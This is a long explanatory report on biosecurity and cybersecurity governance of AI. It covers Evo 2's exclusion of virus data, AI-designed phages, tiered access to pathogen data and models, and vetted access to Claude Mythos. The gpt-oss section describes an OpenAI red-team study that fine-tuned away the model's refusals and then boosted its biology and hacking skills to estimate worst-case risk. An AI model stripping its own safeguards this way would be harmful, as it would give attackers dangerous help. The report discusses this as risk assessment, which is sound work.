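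The larger of Evo 2's two main versions has 40 billion parameters. According to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, March 2026), the developers trained it on 9 trillion base pairs, or letters, of DNA. Its predecessor, Evo 1, was trained on about 300 billion, nearly all from bacteria and other simple organisms.

People have used Evo 2 widely. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026), a review of the first year, reports more than 100,000 downloads of the model from Hugging Face and 48,000 of the training dataset. One group used the model to score variants of a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease, and another used it to sort harmful from harmless mutations in farm animals. Some of the work was plainly done to see whether it was possible. For example, the developers designed stretches of DNA whose open and closed regions spelled "EVO2" in Morse code, and when colleagues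 put the DNA into mouse stem cells, the pattern largely matched the prediction.

### What the exclusion achieved

Hie's team left the viruses out so that nobody could use Evo 2 to create new or more dangerous diseases. They kept viruses that infect only bacteria, called bacteriophages or phages, because these are harmless to people and may be useful in medicine.

The developers then tested whether leaving out the virus data had made Evo 2 less capable with viruses. It did worse at modelling the DNA of human viruses and at predicting the effects of mutations in them. When testers tried to make it generate proteins from dangerous viruses, the results were "effectively random", in Arc Institute's words. The same had happened with ESM3, a protein model whose developers had removed viral proteins from its training data. The exclusion therefore worked as intended in the model as released, and it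 affected other users little, since Evo 2 still worked on DNA from people, plants and bacteria.

Later studies found that this kind of protection does not last once a model's weights are public. Arc had written in *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) that Evo "cannot generate human viral sequences", which is too strong for a model that anyone can download and modify. Withholding the virus data still makes misuse harder and prevents users from generating human viral sequences by accident.

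Few developers do even this much. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds documented safeguards in about 38 (3.2%) of 1,196 models released since September 2024. More than half of those 38 are large general-purpose chatbots. Among the specialised biology models, the share is 1.4%, which works out from Epoch's percentages at 17 models, six of which filtered their training data. Epoch AI's earlier *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* also found safeguards in fewer than 3% of models.

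These figures overstate the problem, because most biology models could not help anyone cause an epidemic and don't need a safeguard. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model* points out that a catalogue can record whether a developer reports safeguards, but not what the model enables. More worryingly, only 2.5% of the models came with a documented risk assessment, so for nearly all of them there is no public sign that anyone checked whether a safeguard was needed. Universities built most of these models, and no rule required them to check. The July 2026 US policy on dangerous biology exempts nearly all work done purely on a computer.

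### Phages designed by AI

In September 2025 Samuel King, Hie and colleagues reported that they had used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to design complete viruses. Arc had long wanted to design a whole working genome with a language model. The team chose ΦX174, a phage with 11 genes and 5,386 letters of DNA, as its template, partly for the phage's history. In 1977 its genome became the first DNA genome to be fully sequenced, and in 2003 scientists assembled it from scratch.

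The models generated thousands of candidate genomes. The team made 285 of them in the laboratory, and 16 (5.6%) produced phages that infected and killed *E. coli* bacteria. Each of the 16 had between 67 and 392 mutations that its closest natural relative lacks. A mixture of the new phages overcame strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to ΦX174, while ΦX174 alone failed. (Arc's 2025 account gives three such strains. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards*, a report on the version that *Science* published in August 2026, gives two.)

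Phages could treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, but bacteria also evolve resistance to phages, so doctors would need a steady supply of new ones. BMJ Group's *Developments in AI designed viruses demonstrate why such research must be done*, an opinion piece that favours openness, stresses that this resistance can appear suddenly and make a phage useless. The need for new phages is a strong reason to continue the work, though nobody has yet tested the AI-designed ones in patients.

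As precautions, the team worked only with harmless laboratory bacteria and kept the part of the virus that determines which bacteria it can infect. All 16 phages grew in two closely related strains of *E. coli* and in none of six others.

Scientists disagreed about how worrying the result was. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Jordi García Ojalvo of Pompeu Fabra University thought the danger was smaller than with ordinary chatbots, because someone has to test every design in a laboratory and most fail. Simon Jackson, who studies phage therapy at Waikato University, added that half of the working phages had picked up mutations, so natural evolution had probably helped. Simon Clarke of the University of Reading was more worried, because the next group to try this may not be as careful.

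García Ojalvo is right that a laboratory is still necessary, which keeps out the lone amateur. The failure rate is less reassuring, because a team that tested 50 designs of this kind, each with an independent 5.6% chance of success, would have about a 94% chance of at least one success. For now, people are protected mostly because the viruses that make them ill are harder to design than ΦX174, and nobody knows how long that will last. Allison Berke, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, says in Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* that early signs of an ability to design such viruses might appear a year or six months before the full ability.

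In a commentary published with the paper, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called the phage result promising but wrote that nobody should use AI to generate genomes of pathogens that infect humans, animals or plants. This rule would limit which questions researchers pursue while still allowing phage research, and a researcher can easily tell whether a project would break it. However, it is only a recommendation. Toby Webster, who works for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, told Scientific American that the field was "running on a lot of goodwill".

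### Sorting virus data into tiers

If a developer's choice to leave data out binds only that developer, the next step is to control the data before any developer has it. *Science* published a proposal to do this in February 2026. Its lead author, Doni Bloomfield, is a law professor at Fordham University, and its senior author, Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, also helped write the Evo 2 paper. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, give the fuller version. They sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by what an AI model could learn from it:

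| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Everyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Registered users, with logs and limits on how much they download |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Users whose identity someone has verified |
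| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular use, inside a secure system |
| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance, inside a secure system |

At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to the data instead of downloading the data. They could export only checked results, and for the most hazardous data they could not export the weights of a model they had trained. Medical researchers already work this way with patient records, for example in England's OpenSAFELY, though not yet for large AI training runs.

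The economic argument for the proposal is good. Students could rebuild GPT-2 because the training data was on the open web and computing was cheap or free. But data on how a mutation changes a virus's behaviour comes from slow experiments by skilled people, so a copycat cannot simply collect it again. Epoch AI also thinks that a lack of data limits biological models more than a lack of computing power does. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if the most dangerous data were secure, developers could release their models openly with less worry.

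How well the proposal would work depends on whether a model needs data on a trait to learn about that trait, which the proposal assumes but acknowledges it has not established. Some models already predict how well a virus will reproduce from its genetic sequence alone. If models can work out the dangerous properties from large amounts of ordinary sequence data, restricting access to data in levels 3 and 4 would protect little, and the tiers would need redrawing. The proposal also covers only new data, so everything already public would stay public and the protection would build up slowly.

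Bloomfield and colleagues thought hard about who should decide. They criticise earlier American rules for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, which they consider too vague. (Their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 use the same phrase, and they say that experts must still turn them into objective rules.) The procedure they propose runs as follows:

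1. Congress creates an independent Pathogen Data Board, which writes the rules and updates them regularly.
2. Before collecting any data, a researcher classifies it with a simple tool from the board.
3. A local or regional committee reviews the classification by a fixed deadline. The board itself reviews the most worrying kinds of experiment.
4. A researcher who disagrees can appeal to an independent body.

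The rules would bind all scientists, including those who take no government money, which would close the largest gap in American biology policy. The deadlines and appeals are meant to avoid the problems seen with human genetic data, where officials can take months to decide on a request and an applicant has almost no way to challenge a refusal. George Davida had the same complaint about the secrecy order on his encryption device. But if only the United States adopted the rules, a laboratory elsewhere could publish the same data, so the proposal is for all countries with major biology laboratories to join.

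### Managed access to biological tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, has worked on the models rather than the data. In January 2026 it published a scheme by Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. What a user must show depends on the tool's risk and on whether the user wants to download the whole model or only send requests to it on somebody else's server:

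| Risk level and example | To use it on a server | To download it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: predicts whether proteins bind to each other | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2: general model of DNA or proteins, with no laboratory proof that its designs work | Nothing | Identity and a relevant affiliation |
| 3: redesigns one virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy | Identity and a relevant affiliation | Also a link to the scientific community and a reason |
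| 4: trained on dangerous pathogens and checked against new experiments | Also a link to the scientific community and a reason | Also a specific, documented project |

The level 2 example fits Evo 2 as of February 2025. Under this scheme, Arc would have let everyone use the model on a server but asked for something like a university email address before a download. There has since been some laboratory proof, from the phages, which Carter and Butchello treat as a possible reason to move a model up a level. By then people had already downloaded Evo 2 many thousands of times. A tool's rating can go up as people learn what it does, but Arc can no longer respond as it could have if it had kept the weights.

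A student could download a level 2 model, or use a level 3 model on a server, with just a university address and an automated check. To download a level 3 model, the student would have to show an identity document or join a video call, and also have some link to science, such as a publication or a conference, or else offer a reasonable explanation. For a level 4 download, the student would need a real project with funding papers or institutional support, and the host might contact a supervisor. A hobbyist without a university could point to membership of a relevant group, but would struggle at level 4.

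A laboratory in a poor country would go through the same steps at a disadvantage, because tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at famous, wealthy institutions. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about this. They asked for flexible criteria, human review of unusual cases, and free or cheap access. A small laboratory might still gain overall from a good server, because an open model is of little use to people without the computers or expertise to run it. But running such a server costs money, and having the US government host it might deter foreign scientists. One interviewee said that some researchers would hesitate to give their names, fearing that their interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

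Under the data tiers, a small laboratory would also need the secure system for levels 3 and 4. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for building a shared system and suggest charging users fees to cover its running costs. Unless someone waived the fees, the laboratories with the least money would have the most trouble paying them.

Scientists who build the models have a different reason to resist access restrictions. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees says it took years to persuade them to give credit for open-source software. Most would not give the same credit for a model that people must apply to use, and the laboratory would have to pay to host it for years. NTI proposes that funders offer cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. This would help with hosting costs but would not help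 scientists get promoted. Most scientific journals also still require authors to share their data and tools, though they can make exceptions. *Science* published a Microsoft study of weaknesses in how DNA suppliers screen orders, with the riskier data and tools behind tiered access.

### The cost to vaccine and outbreak research

The data that could help someone make a virus worse is often the data that vaccine designers need, because they want to prepare for mutations that let a virus escape immunity. A model with no virus data is therefore a poor tool for this work, and the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the most competitive AI models draw on all the data available. Evo 2's developers accepted this limitation for all users. Tiered access would in principle hinder vaccine research less, because a vaccine laboratory could still apply for the data.

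Speed matters most in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same Virginia academic, applies the proposal to the events of early 2020. Scientists openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such results to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this research would probably have fallen under level 3 or 4.

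Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw the problem and would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a serious outbreak. The objection is that somebody has to decide when an outbreak is serious, and in January 2020 nobody knew. A committee that had not yet met would have had to decide, and even a short delay could have held up vaccines and tests.

The genome itself, as a plain sequence, would have been level 1, so researchers would only have had to register to get it. GISAID, a database that many flu and coronavirus researchers use, already requires an institutional email address and acceptance of its terms. American researchers also studied COVID-19 patient records through a secure national system during the pandemic, so controlled access does not have to stop urgent work. But sharing laboratory results between vaccine companies on several continents would be harder than sharing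 medical records within one country.

A better rule would open the data automatically when an unfamiliar virus starts to infect people, and leave the committee to decide whether to restrict later results. This would avoid the delay, but it would needlessly release some data about viruses that never spread, and anything released before the committee acted would stay public. Those drawbacks would have been worth accepting in January 2020, because the virus was already spreading and the people who most needed the data were trying to stop it.

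## Open weights or vetted access to the strongest models

The Munich student rebuilt GPT-2 with a few hundred euros and some free computing, but only a few large companies can afford to train the strongest general models of 2026. Outsiders who want to study one of these models therefore depend on what its developer gives them. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. Anthropic withheld the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and let only selected organisations use the model.

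### The worst-case test of gpt-oss

gpt-oss is a pair of language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, named after their approximate size in billions of parameters. They were OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) recount in *Beyond the Binary*, the company delayed the release, citing safety concerns.

Developers of open models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. That figure means little once the weights are public, because anyone can train the refusals away. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), a team at OpenAI, therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could, and tested that. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they describe the attacker they had in mind. This person has technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars'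 worth of computing, but can't build such a model from scratch. The test had four steps:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. It kept its general abilities.
2. They trained it further in two dangerous subjects. For biology they used specialist material and practice at searching the web, and for hacking they used puzzles from security competitions.
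3. They tested the modified model on laboratory problems, questions about biological threats, harder hacking puzzles and simulated computer networks.
4. They compared its scores with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and its biology scores also with those of three Chinese open-weight models.

OpenAI calls a model's biological capability "High" if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat, and had already judged o3 to be below that level. The modified gpt-oss improved a lot in biology but still did worse than o3 on nearly every test, and worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It did slightly better than the other open models overall. The hacking training made little difference, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into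 the simulated networks without hints.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could raise the model to High capability, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model stayed below High. Another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests, and OpenAI released the weights.

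This was a much better test than counting refusals. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival models, so they probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. Other flaws had the opposite effect. They used small training sets and simple tools, and they did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Someone may find a better way to retrain the same weights in two years, and OpenAI cannot recall them. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the test and judged the result.

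The team found that cutting some of the biology data by about half had no visible effect on the model's ability. Evo 2's developers removed a whole class of viruses from the training data, and this made their model worse with those viruses. To make a model safer this way, a developer probably has to remove nearly everything on the subject.

Few academics could repeat the full test, since it required OpenAI's training system and a large budget. A university group that wants to publish a model could still do the first step, removing refusals, because it is cheap. The group would learn what its model would do for someone who bypasses the safeguards, but not what capabilities a well-funded attacker could add.

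### The marginal-risk method

OpenAI's comparison with other open models is a partial version of a method for estimating marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Applied to the fear that an open model would help a novice make a dangerous virus, their six steps look like this:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is and what they would do with the model.
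2. Establish the existing risk, which here means what the novice could do with a search engine and textbooks.
3. Establish the existing defences, such as the checks that companies run on orders for DNA.
4. Gather evidence of how much the open model adds, given those tools and defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk, for example by tightening the checks on DNA orders.
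6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The studies often lacked a proper baseline. For example, a study might show that a model gives out dangerous information without checking whether a web search does too. They concluded that these studies could not show by themselves that open models add risk, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

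In a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice and colleagues (2023) asked students without scientific training to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested several pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. The exercise showed that the safeguards of 2023 were weak, but it could not show how much the chatbots helped, because no second group tried the same task with only a search engine and nobody tried the laboratory work.

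The method is a good guide to what a study should measure, but it does not settle what to do while the evidence is missing. If a developer may release a model until someone proves that it adds risk, an incomplete study counts in favour of release. That default is sensible for a tool that writes spam, but much less sensible for an irreversible release that could contribute to a pandemic.

Small increases in capability can also each pass and still add up, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge about their own work. On tests run with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than one of the Chinese models, and later releases could each add a similar amount. OpenAI's first question partly solves this, because the High threshold stays fixed while the best open model keeps improving. But the threshold applies only to OpenAI. Every developer would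 have to test against the same fixed level to catch the build-up across the whole field, and that level would work best if it described what people can do with a model.

### Trials with novices

Two controlled trials published in February 2026 each compared participants who could use both the internet and AI models from mid-2025 with participants who had only the internet. The MIT exercise had no such comparison.

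*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on tasks done entirely on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied novices working in a laboratory.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Tasks | Eight sets of biology questions and programming problems, some taking up to 13 hours | Five laboratory tasks over eight weeks, which together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence |
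| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |

The computer trial found a large effect. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four test sets for which expert scores existed. That comparison was a little unfair, since the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The results for most test sets also came from just ten people, from subjects such as English and philosophy, who alternated between working with and without AI. Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models often did better alone than with a novice using them. About 90% of participants said the models' safeguards gave them little trouble.

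The laboratory trial was larger and more realistic. Participants, mostly undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. They tried to make a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubles a novice's chances. There were signs of a smaller benefit: 69% of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about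 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

METR (2026) points out that, before the trial, one of the AI models had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. One explanation for the weak laboratory result is tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up only by doing the work. If that were the full explanation, better models would not help much.

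*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives another explanation, based on the participants' notebooks and chats. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them together. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces with the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

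Sixty people in the AI group ordered materials. If all of them had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at laboratory work. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that the models of 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written questions better.

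The laboratory result is therefore weak evidence about the models people use now, though it was reassuring about those available in mid-2025, when OpenAI released gpt-oss. A repeat with current models should include people with some training, who may be the greater concern. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than complete novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign of this in their trial, but could check it only for growing cells.

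### The dispute over open weights

In May 2025 Anthropic warned that it could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek updated R1, an open-weight model that later scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues use the two models to show how little one company's caution achieves when another publishes a similar model with few checks, although those benchmarks do not measure biological risk.

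Özcan and colleagues propose that how openly a model is released should depend on how safe it has been shown to be. Government AI safety institutes would set risk thresholds with experts in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Most models would stay open. A model above the threshold that was still useful to science would go only to verified researchers, much as medical databases share patient records. Other researchers could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use a model without copying its weights. They accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open release.

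Giving the weights to verified researchers is the weakest part of this plan. If 100 laboratories each had a copy and an independent 0.5% chance per year of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak within a year would be about 39%. The sandbox is safer, and students could use it too, because a student who misbehaved would have no copy of the weights to pass on. But it would need funding, and some research on a model's internals needs more freedom than a sandbox normally allows.

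The LessWrong essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that releasing some models openly would do more good than harm even if many people died as a result. The author guesses that openly releasing models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year on average, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by the author's count killed about 30 million people. The author still favors release because outside researchers could use the weights to study how to keep far more powerful systems under control, and because the public would see what AI can do. The author puts the chance that AI eventually takes over at roughly 30%, so even a small reduction in that chance would outweigh a great many deaths.

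Both sides of this calculation are guesses. The essay estimates that the chance of such a pandemic rises by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of 0.1 points gives 30,000 deaths a year, so the total of 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points or pandemics deadlier than COVID-19. The benefit is even harder to estimate. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones, which are less dangerous to publish. The author conceded that the benefit was quite uncertain, and does not campaign for such releases.

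The essay also names conditions that would change its conclusion. The author would probably oppose open weights for models that greatly speed up AI research, can copy themselves and survive without help, or can speed up the development of new biological weapons. Open weights would also matter less if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that restricting AI to prevent hacking mainly hurts defenders. They outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation. They also have open models and good reason to avoid closed ones, whose developers can monitor and block them. Saxe would therefore make the best closed models widely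 available, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He also wants American companies to release stronger open models, because otherwise much of the world's software may come to depend on Chinese ones.

Saxe is right that attackers who use open models escape any restriction on closed ones, but they are limited by what the open models can do. If a closed model can find flaws that no open model can, limiting access to it gives defenders a head start until open models catch up. Mosk's study of the firms with early access to Mythos supports Saxe on another point, since the firms disclosed many more flaws without any increase in the number exploited. But Mosk could not test what attackers would have done with the same model.

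Much of this disagreement depends on the offence-defence balance, which is better for defenders in software than in biology because a vaccine takes far longer to reach everyone than a software update. Saxe's argument is therefore fairly strong for hacking but does not apply to biology, so a single rule for all open weights would be wrong for at least one of the two.

### How far open models trail

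Defenders' head start depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Saxe put the gap at "only a few months" in July 2026 but gave no measurement. The April 2026 essay defending open models against the alarm over Mythos gave 6 to 18 months. By that estimate, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview should appear between October 2026 and October 2027.

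The figures differ partly because the gap depends on the task. A model can catch up on general benchmarks while staying behind at finding software flaws. The figures also cover only models that companies have announced, so the real gap is longer if a company keeps a stronger model to itself for several months.

A head start of several months is useful to a company that can fix its software in that time, but it may be useless to a hospital that updates its machines once a year. In biology, it would allow time for some preparation, such as better checks on DNA orders, but not for a large programme of vaccine research, which would take years.

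### Who gets access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but limited access to partners in Project Glasswing and around 40 other organisations that run or build critical systems. ITPro noted that this ruled out independent benchmarks. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Amazon, Apple and Microsoft were among the companies with access. OpenAI followed on 30 April by limiting GPT-5.4-Cyber, its model for security work, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026), a website about software security.

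Anyone can now buy access to Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model at the same price, but that Fable has extra safeguards for hacking and biology. Vetting now mainly determines who may use the model without those safeguards.

In October Anthropic merged its access schemes for security work into one programme with three tiers. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the conditions:

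| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to attacks, analysing malware and similar work | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software, and researchers with a record of reported flaws |
| Red Team | Also authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Tests of safety-critical systems such as power grids and flight systems, with the fewest restrictions | A small group of organisations, which Anthropic vets together with the US government |

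At the end of November, Anthropic also offered Mythos 5.2 to verified security teams in the American public sector through a cloud service for government customers.

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times larger, because it surveyed only a limited number of partners. The numbers are impressive even without that adjustment, but they count flaws found, and finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. They also don't measure what the excluded researchers would have found with the same model.

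Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how the two companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Security firms used to compete mainly on staff, data and infrastructure. Now a firm that Anthropic rejects may fall behind a rival that it accepted, and Anthropic also sells its own security products. An independent body could at least hear appeals from rejected applicants, as Bloomfield and colleagues proposed for data on dangerous viruses.

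Access for biology is more institutional. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions that already have a contract with the company. OpenAI reviews an institution's governance, biosafety and security controls before granting access. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program is one way for organisations to get access to Mythos.

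### What vetting means for students and independent researchers

A hobbyist or student without a university's backing can apply to only part of Anthropic's security programme. Individuals, including independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, can apply for the Defense tier without an expensive business account. They cannot apply for the Red Team tier, so someone who wants to practise authorised attacks has to join an organisation first.

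The conditions in the Reuters report do not mention students. Someone who has already reported flaws could reasonably apply as an independent researcher, whatever their age or degree. Someone who is still learning would find it harder, because they lack the track record that the better tool would help them build. Google did not ask the Munich student for a track record, but Anthropic has a much better reason to be careful, since a model that finds flaws is more dangerous than a batch of chips. Even so, its checks favour people already established in the profession.

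Everyone else has to use the public models. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic says that the safeguards on these models block most cyber work, and that it is still trying to make them block fewer harmless requests. A student can therefore use Fable for ordinary programming, but it may refuse an exercise from a computer security course. Customers who want to study how to break codes face separate limits.

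There is little public evidence on how much legitimate academic work these safeguards block. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers in the life sciences. AppSec Santa describes a security practitioner whom Claude blocked one morning and whose application Anthropic approved the same afternoon. If approvals are usually that quick, the scheme delays established researchers very little. But one practitioner's good experience is not evidence about applicants the company rejected, or about students who never applied because they assumed they would not qualify. The companies could settle the question by publishing how many people apply, how many they accept and how long they take, with separate figures for individuals.

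Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 places for scientists, free or at a discount, for one year. This helps laboratories with little money, but a lower price does not remove any safeguards, and the vetting programmes exist because some research needs fewer of them.

A university could vouch for its students, as in the scheme that Carter and Butchello proposed for biological tools. A supervisor could also take responsibility for a named project. For security courses, developers could provide a less restricted model inside a closed practice network, where students could attack only that network's machines. A hobbyist with no institution would need another way to earn trust, such as a record of finding small flaws with ordinary tools.

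Even successful applicants do not get the weights. They can ask Mythos to examine software, but they cannot inspect the model's internals to see how it reaches an answer, or retrain it to test whether its safeguards hold. Researchers who want to do either have to use gpt-oss or another open model, which is weaker than the best closed ones. Many of them can accept this, since much research on how models work uses small models anyway. The gap matters more for research on abilities that only the strongest models have, which outsiders can study only as far as the developers let them.

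## The NSA's 2026 request to pause AI code-breaking research

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI used their companies' unreleased AI models to find weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They told the US government, and the NSA reportedly asked them to stop looking for more. The fear this time was that somebody would break codes that nearly everyone uses, whereas in the 1970s the agency had mainly worried that academics would publish codes it could not break.

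The companies have described their findings in public, but almost everything known about the pause comes from unnamed sources. By 8 December the NSA had responded to the reports without saying whether it had made the request.

### What the companies found

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) wrote that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, "in recent months". The companies said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when. They have not named the affected systems and are keeping their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret. They also say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public.

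Outsiders cannot check these claims, but officials in two countries support the main one. On 2 December the NSA publicly warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. The warning is quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). British officials confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw no immediate threat. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, said his company had been briefed. He advised people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer method that does similar work with shorter keys. On 7 December the *New York Times* also named elliptic curves as an area of concern, according to *Un cri de cœur chiffré* (Grubbs, 2026), an essay by a cryptographer at the University of Michigan.

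### Why a software update is not enough

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found are in the mathematics behind the encryption's design, and the companies point out that the weaknesses have always existed. A programming mistake, by contrast, leaves the design sound, and the maker can send out a corrected version.

RSA encryption relies on a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but there is no publicly known way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product in a reasonable time. Someone who found a fast way to do this could attack every program that uses RSA, even those with no programming errors.

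Longer keys can help if a new method saves an attacker only part of the work, but if it saves most of the work, the only remedy is to switch to encryption based on different mathematics. Such encryption already exists because researchers have long expected that a large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could break both RSA and elliptic curves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published standards for this post-quantum cryptography, which should resist such a computer. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect these standards.

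Switching takes years because both ends of a connection have to support the new method, and the old methods are built into many devices that their owners rarely update. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have more money and expertise than most organisations, had expected to need several years. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that the operators of US national security systems already faced a deadline of 1 January. The NSA also wants them to build systems whose algorithms are easier to replace, since researchers expect attacks to keep improving.

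Switching to post-quantum encryption also doesn't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt once they can. Suppose a foreign intelligence service records a diplomatic message in 2026 that has to stay secret until 2040, and learns to break its encryption in 2030. If the sender switched in 2027, later messages would be protected but not that one.

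### The reported pause

VandeHei (2026), the head of the news site Axios, gives the fullest account of the private talks in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He reports that the administration and the leading AI companies had been discussing the problem since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, which is a stronger claim than the joint statement makes.

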